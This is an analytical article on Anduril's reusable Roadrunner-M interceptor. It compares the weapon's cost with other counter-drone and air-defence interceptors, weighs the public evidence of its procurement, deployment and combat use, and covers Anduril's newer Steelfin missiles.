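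Merops is far cheaper than Roadrunner. Its interceptor, the Surveyor, is a propeller drone widely reported to cost about $15,000. Rozouvan, in *US deployed more than 20 Merops C-UASs in CENTCOM for Iran operations*, reports that the Army bought 13,000 of them within about eight days of the start of its 2026 campaign against Iran. At $15,000 each, that is $195 million, less than the Pentagon agreed to pay in 2024 for some 500 Roadrunner-Ms and the jammers. Ukraine's interceptor drones are cheaper still, though their price doesn't include the skilled pilots most of them need.

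| Interceptor | Approximate price | Approximate speed | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner-M | $125,000–$500,000 (estimates) | "High subsonic" (Anduril) | Group 3 drones; also cruise missiles and larger aircraft, according to Anduril |
| Coyote Block 2 | $100,000–$139,000 | 550–600 km/h | Drones in Groups 1–3 |
| Merops Surveyor | $15,000 | 280 km/h | Propeller drones, including Shaheds |
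| Ukrainian interceptor drones | $1,000–$5,000 | 300 km/h | Propeller drones, including Shaheds |
| Stinger | $400,000 | Over twice the speed of sound | Low-flying aircraft, drones and some cruise missiles, at short range |
| Rolling Airframe Missile (naval) | Just under $1 million | Over twice the speed of sound | Anti-ship missiles, aircraft and drones near the ship |
| Standard Missile-2 (naval) | $2.5 million | Over three times the speed of sound | Aircraft and cruise missiles at long range |

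Which of these prices matter depends on how fast the target flies. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at about 180 km/h, so a Surveyor can chase it down, though closing a 10 km gap takes about six minutes. A cruise missile flying at 800 km/h is too fast to chase, so the Surveyor could only try to meet it head-on. Russia has also put jet engines on some of its Shaheds, which makes them much harder for propeller drones to catch.

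Roadrunner-M is an expensive way to stop ordinary Shaheds, with or without reuse. Against cruise missiles, the alternatives are Stingers and naval missiles, and at $250,000 Roadrunner-M is cheaper than any of them even if it never returns. At $500,000, about one launch in five would have to end in a return for it to match a Stinger's cost. If Roadrunner has an economic case, it is probably against cruise missiles, and it depends mostly on the purchase price and on Roadrunner-M being able to hit a cruise missile, which Anduril has claimed but not publicly demonstrated.

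Buyers are pushing prices down. Breaking Defense's *Army launches search for counter-drone missile priced under $150K* (2026) describes an August request for a missile that can hit Group 2 and 3 drones more than 16 km away, and ideally 25 km. The Army wants at least 5,000, and they must fit Coyote's launcher, which seems to rule out Roadrunner at any price. The reported requirements don't mention recovery. Under a separate programme, the Army hopes to buy other interceptors for less than $250,000. The start-up X-Bow already offers an interceptor for under $100,000, according to Axios' *X-Bow's new drone killer costs less than $100,000* (2026). Israel is reportedly looking at about $50,000 per interceptor in its talks with Anduril, which in Globes' view points to the smaller Anvil unless Anduril cuts Roadrunner's price sharply.

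### Is cost the right test?

Comparisons like these are often expressed as a cost-exchange ratio, the cost of the interceptors used divided by the cost of the target they destroy. According to TWZ, a long-range attack drone may cost as little as $50,000. Against a drone at that price, the ratio is 5 for a $250,000 Roadrunner-M, 2.8 for a $139,000 Coyote and 0.3 for a Surveyor. It is about 87 for the latest Patriot missile, the PAC-3 MSE, if that missile costs $4.4 million, the price implied by the Army's 2027 request as reported by Army Recognition.

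The ratio depends on the assumed price of the target. Breaking Defense's *Here's how the Army plans to spend nearly $1 billion* gives a price of $4,000 for a Shahed, far below most estimates. At that price, Roadrunner-M's ratio rises from 5 to more than 60.

Some analysts think the ratio is the wrong measure. In CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, Wes Rumbaugh argues that it leaves out the value of whatever the interceptor protects. US warships in the Red Sea were guarding a route that carried about 10% of seaborne trade in 2023. Cheap weapons can also add risk. The USS Gravely, a $2 billion destroyer, once stopped an anti-ship missile with its Phalanx gun. The shells probably cost less than the missile, but the missile came within a mile of the ship and its crew before the gun stopped it. Captains also can't always pick the cheapest weapon, because ships sail with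 missiles chosen for the worst threats they might meet, and protecting other vessels takes more range than self-defence does.

Peter Mitchell, a US Army officer, makes a similar case in an essay for the Modern War Institute, arguing that an interceptor's cost should be compared with "the loss it prevents". His main example is Iran's launch of 200 ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, which no cheap interceptor could have stopped. He accepts that using a Patriot missile on a $500 drone is unsustainable, and wants the military to speed up its purchases of cheaper interceptors such as Coyote.

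An expensive interceptor can be worth firing, but the value of the building or ship it protects doesn't tell a buyer which interceptor to choose, because that value is the same whichever one saves it. The buyer also needs to know how often each one hits. Suppose a strike would destroy a $100 million site. Paying $150,000 more for a Roadrunner-M than for a $100,000 interceptor would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of stopping the attack by 0.15 percentage points. But the buyer could instead spend the money on a second $100,000 interceptor. Two that each hit 70% of the time would together stop 91% of attackers if their misses were independent, so one Roadrunner-M would have to do better than that. Anduril has published no hit rate, so a buyer without access to the test data can't make this comparison.

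Money and interceptor stocks also run out, however valuable the target. Rumbaugh concedes that the United States can't afford to "play catch" with Houthi missiles indefinitely. An analysis cited by DroneXL (2026) found that the war with Iran had used up nearly half the US stockpile of Patriot interceptors. By September fewer than 1,000 were left, according to TechRadar's *X-Bow lands an $11 million deal to build interceptors*. The Army has asked for $12.2 billion to buy 2,798 PAC-3 MSEs in fiscal 2027, up from 357 the year before.

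Reuse is more valuable when interceptors are scarce, which the cost per launch doesn't reflect. A destroyer can't easily reload far from port, so an interceptor that returns from a false alarm is still available for the next attack. That may justify paying more for a Roadrunner-M than for a Coyote, provided the Roadrunner-M can land on a moving deck.

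## Who has bought it, and has it worked?

The US military is the only confirmed buyer of Roadrunner, and it has published almost nothing about how well the aircraft works. It ordered $12.5 million of early hardware in December 2022 and more than 500 aircraft less than two years later.

### Special Operations Command

When Anduril unveiled Roadrunner, Luckey wrote on Twitter that it was "operationally validated with an existing U.S. government customer". Anduril was not allowed to name the customer, but the technology news site 404 Media found that it was probably US Special Operations Command. A procurement record showed that the command had signed for something described as "Roadrunner", and a Pentagon budget document for fiscal 2024 also mentioned the aircraft.

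The Los Angeles Times' figures for the command's spending fit this account. However, the $19.15 million for fiscal 2024 is only a request, not the amount Congress granted or the command spent. It is also unclear how many aircraft the earlier $12.5 million bought. It would cover 50 at $250,000 each, but early hardware usually costs more, and some of the money may have paid for nests, spares or engineering.

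The command was an obvious first customer because Roadrunner could work with the sensors and software that the command was already getting from Anduril. In January 2022 it had made Anduril its main partner for counter-drone systems, under a contract worth up to about $1 billion over ten years.

### The Pentagon order and the factory

Anduril announced a $250 million Pentagon contract for more than 500 Roadrunner-Ms on 8 October 2024. Trimble reports in *Anduril To Produce Roadrunner-M Interceptors For Defense Department* that the order extended existing production and followed a deployment of Roadrunner-M in January 2024. Anduril said deliveries would begin before the end of 2024 and continue through 2025.

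To keep to that schedule, Anduril had to build at least 33 aircraft a month for 15 months. At the end of April 2025 it posted a photograph of dozens of Roadrunners, which SOFX's *Anduril Begins Mass Production of Roadrunner Interceptor Drone* (2025) took as confirmation that full manufacturing had begun. Dozens of aircraft would be a month or two of output at the required rate. The photograph is good evidence of a production line, but doesn't show whether it was on schedule. Neither Anduril nor the Pentagon seems to have announced that the order is complete.

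Anduril also plans to build Roadrunner at Arsenal-1, a large factory near Columbus, Ohio, that it announced in January 2025. It named Roadrunner among the site's first products and aimed to start production there in mid-2026. The 2024 order was due before then, so Anduril had to build those aircraft elsewhere. It is unclear whether the Ohio factory has made any Roadrunners yet. Its capacity will matter more if Anduril receives a large export order.

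### The Navy's destroyers

In March 2025, TWZ reported that the US Navy would put Coyote and Roadrunner interceptors on destroyers escorting the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford. The Navy had spent more than a year shooting down Houthi drones with expensive missiles and wanted a cheaper option on board before the ships sailed that summer.

Reports conflict on whether Roadrunner went to sea. Everstine reported in Aviation Week in 2026 (*U.S. Navy Installs More Counter-UAS Systems On Destroyers*) that the Navy had installed Coyote and Roadrunner on four destroyers, beginning with USS Bainbridge. Published photographs of the ships show Coyote launchers but no Roadrunner nests.

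Both could be right. Everstine's statement about two weapons and four ships would be accurate if three ships carried Coyote and one carried Roadrunner. A crew could also strap a nest, which is a box, to the deck for one deployment and remove it afterwards, and a photograph shows only part of a ship on one day. Or Everstine may have described the Navy's original plan as if the Navy had carried it out in full. Aviation Week is a specialist publication and its statement is explicit, so at least one destroyer has probably carried Roadrunner, but there seems to be no picture to confirm it.

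Everstine also writes that the Navy expanded the installations after "real-world successes in the Middle East". That phrase covers low-cost counter-drone systems as a group, and Coyote already had a record of destroying drones in the region, so it is not evidence that Roadrunner succeeded there.

Even a confirmed installation wouldn't show that Roadrunner can land on a ship. A destroyer's deck pitches and rolls, and there are antennas, missile hatches and people near any spot where a small jet might come down on its tail. There seems to be no public record of a Roadrunner landing at sea. If it can't land on a ship, a navy could still fire Roadrunner-M as a single-use weapon, but it would be paying for legs, landing fuel and steerable exhaust that it couldn't use.

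### Kuwait

Kuwait could become a much bigger customer than the Pentagon. On 5 June 2026 the US State Department approved a possible sale to Kuwait of Anduril counter-drone equipment for an estimated $1.98 billion. This approval comes fairly early in a government-to-government arms sale. Congress then had 30 days to block the deal, which it rarely does. After that the two governments negotiate a formal offer, and the Pentagon normally orders equipment from the manufacturer only once the buyer has signed.

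The $1.98 billion is best understood as a maximum. In January, the Pentagon agency that manages these sales attached its standard caution to a different Kuwaiti purchase, saying that the published value is for the highest estimated quantity and that the actual value "will be lower" (DSCA, 2026). Breaking Defense also noted that quantities and totals often change during negotiations.

The Kuwait figure is a maximum for a whole air defence network, in which Roadrunner-M is one item among many. The official notice, which Al Defaiya's *Kuwait to Receive Anduril’s Counter-Unmanned Aerial Systems Platforms* (2026) reproduces almost in full, also covers command centres, generators, training and support. It gives no quantities, which is usual for "non-major defense equipment", the category that all of the equipment falls under. If Kuwait spent a tenth of the total on Roadrunner-Ms at $250,000 each,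 it would get about 800, more than the 500 in the 2024 order. It could instead buy a few dozen for the airport and spend the rest on towers and jammers.

There is no public sign that Kuwait had signed by early December 2026. That is not unusual after six months. The United States approved the sale of NASAMS, a ground-based missile system, to Kuwait in October 2022. Janes found no confirmation that Kuwait was going ahead until April 2026, when a Pentagon contract named it as a customer for one of the system's missiles. Iran's attacks give Kuwait a reason to move faster this time.

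They may also have led Kuwait to another supplier. *MARSS wins $489m Kuwait counter-drone defence contract* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the British company MARSS won a $489 million contract in October for a nationwide Kuwaiti counter-drone system. Kuwait could still buy from Anduril. The American notice assigns Anduril's equipment to Kuwait's military police, so the two systems might protect different sites or belong to different forces. But Kuwait now has less need for a second set of sensors and control software, so it might want a smaller package from Anduril, perhaps with a larger share of interceptors.

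### The evidence that it works

Anduril's video of a Roadrunner-M destroying a jet-powered target drone is the clearest public evidence that the weapon can intercept a target. But Anduril chose the target, the conditions and which flight to publish. Outside witnesses watched the Nevada demonstration, but the aircraft did not carry out a live attack.

Luckey's phrase "operationally validated" suggests the customer ran its own tests. He didn't say what they involved, and the customer has published no results. The phrase could mean anything from a few successful flights on a test range to months of use at a base.

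Anduril has also said that Roadrunner-M has been deployed for combat evaluation since January 2024. Trimble describes a deployment that month too, but his article was about Anduril's announcement, so it may not be independent confirmation. A combat evaluation puts a weapon where its crew might need to fire it, but doesn't mean that they have fired it or hit anything.

The 2024 order may be more informative than any of these statements. Officials placed it about nine months after the deployment began, when they could see results that the public can't. If Roadrunner-M had performed badly, they would have had little reason to order 500 more. But they also needed protection quickly after a drone killed three American soldiers in January 2024 at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, and militaries in that position sometimes buy a promising weapon before they finish testing it.

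### The search for a combat kill

No public report seems to confirm that a Roadrunner-M has ever destroyed a target in combat. The most likely setting was the 2026 war with Iran, because Iran launched large numbers of Shaheds, the kind of drone Anduril built Roadrunner-M to stop. Reports on American interceptors used against Shaheds are about other products, mainly Coyote and Merops. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat* is a typical example.

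Secrecy could explain some of the silence. Special Operations Command was Roadrunner's first customer and wouldn't let Anduril use its name, so it might also keep quiet about a success. Militaries also often report how many drones they shot down without specifying which weapon hit each one. Still, the use of Coyote and Merops in the same region has become public, and Anduril likes publicity and would have good reason to ask permission to announce a kill. Given the silence, Roadrunner-M probably didn't play a large part in the war. The silence is much weaker evidence that the weapon doesn't work, since a few hundred interceptors spread over many bases may have had few chances to attack.

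Some of those chances depend on sensors. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that a larger share of drones than of ballistic missiles may have got through, based on figures from Gulf militaries. Drones fly low and slowly, can hide behind terrain, and may look like birds or ground clutter on radar. A crew willing to launch Roadrunner-M early still can't respond to a drone that no sensor has detected.

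One supposed combat success for Roadrunner belongs to a different Anduril product, the Fly-Away Kit. Hours into the American and Israeli offensive that began on 28 February 2026, US forces defeated small drones over an important military installation. General Gregory Guillot, who heads US Northern Command, told senators about the incident in March and credited the kit, a portable counter-drone system with a team of 11 soldiers. Robotics Press' *U.S. Northern Command says it thwarted a drone threat*, which reads like machine-written text, called the kit "consistent with Anduril's Roadrunner-plus-Pulsar layered architecture" and treated the incident as combat proof of the company's products.

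The kit's interceptor is Anvil, the quadcopter that rams its target, Military Times reported. The kit also contains a Pulsar jammer. Guillot didn't specify whether his soldiers rammed the drones or jammed them, but neither method involves Roadrunner.

### Failures elsewhere at Anduril

Roadrunner has no combat record, but several other interceptors have been used in combat in Ukraine. Fortem's DroneHunter, an American design, began combat testing there in 2022. Anduril says it has shipped hundreds of systems to Ukraine, but Reuters' late 2025 article *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* names only ALTIUS and Ghost drones among them.

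That investigation found crashes and other failures involving both types, but reported none involving Roadrunner. The failures are weak evidence about Roadrunner, which is a different aircraft with different engines. The possible connection is Lattice, which carries an operator's orders to a Roadrunner-M, including the order to return. A fault in Lattice could therefore matter as much as one in the aircraft. After Reuters asked for comment, Anduril published a blog post about testing problems that covered Lattice as well as the two drones. Reuters did not link any Lattice problem to air defence.

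Anduril called such failures "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process". That is a fair defence of a prototype, but less convincing for ALTIUS, which Anduril was already describing as battle-ready when two crashed in Air Force tests in the same month. A similar description of Roadrunner-M deserves some caution because no test results support it.

### Steelfin

Anduril unveiled Steelfin, a family of single-use missiles, on 12 October 2026. Anduril can swap the missiles' stages to suit different threats, according to *Anduril interceptor adapts to emerging threats via swappable stages* (Szondy, 2026). It hopes that sharing components across the family will let it build the missiles in large numbers.

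Steelfin is partly meant for threats that Roadrunner was never designed to handle. *Anduril unveils Steelfin surface-to-air interceptor family* (Singsit, 2026) lists planned targets ranging from drones and cruise missiles to ballistic and hypersonic weapons. Roadrunner is a high-subsonic jet and can't chase a ballistic missile. Brose stressed in 2023 that it wasn't a replacement for Patriot, The War Zone reported, which left Anduril with nothing to sell for those targets. Brian Moran, Anduril's vice president for Europe, now presents Steelfin as a more affordable missile to use alongside Patriot. He said in Defense News' *US arms firm Anduril could make interceptors in Europe, executive says* (2026) that he hoped to involve Poland and would consider other European partners.

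At the lower end, though, Steelfin and Roadrunner-M would have the same targets, including cruise missiles, the targets for which Roadrunner-M's cost is easiest to justify. If Anduril can sell a small Steelfin for about the price of a Roadrunner-M, buyers facing a mass attack would have little reason to pay for a landing system they would rarely use.

That competition is some years away, since Steelfin's flight tests aren't due until 2027 and Roadrunner-M is already in production. Whatever Steelfin costs, Roadrunner-M would still have the advantage that it can be recalled after launch, so Steelfin is more likely to replace it against mass attacks than against uncertain radar contacts.
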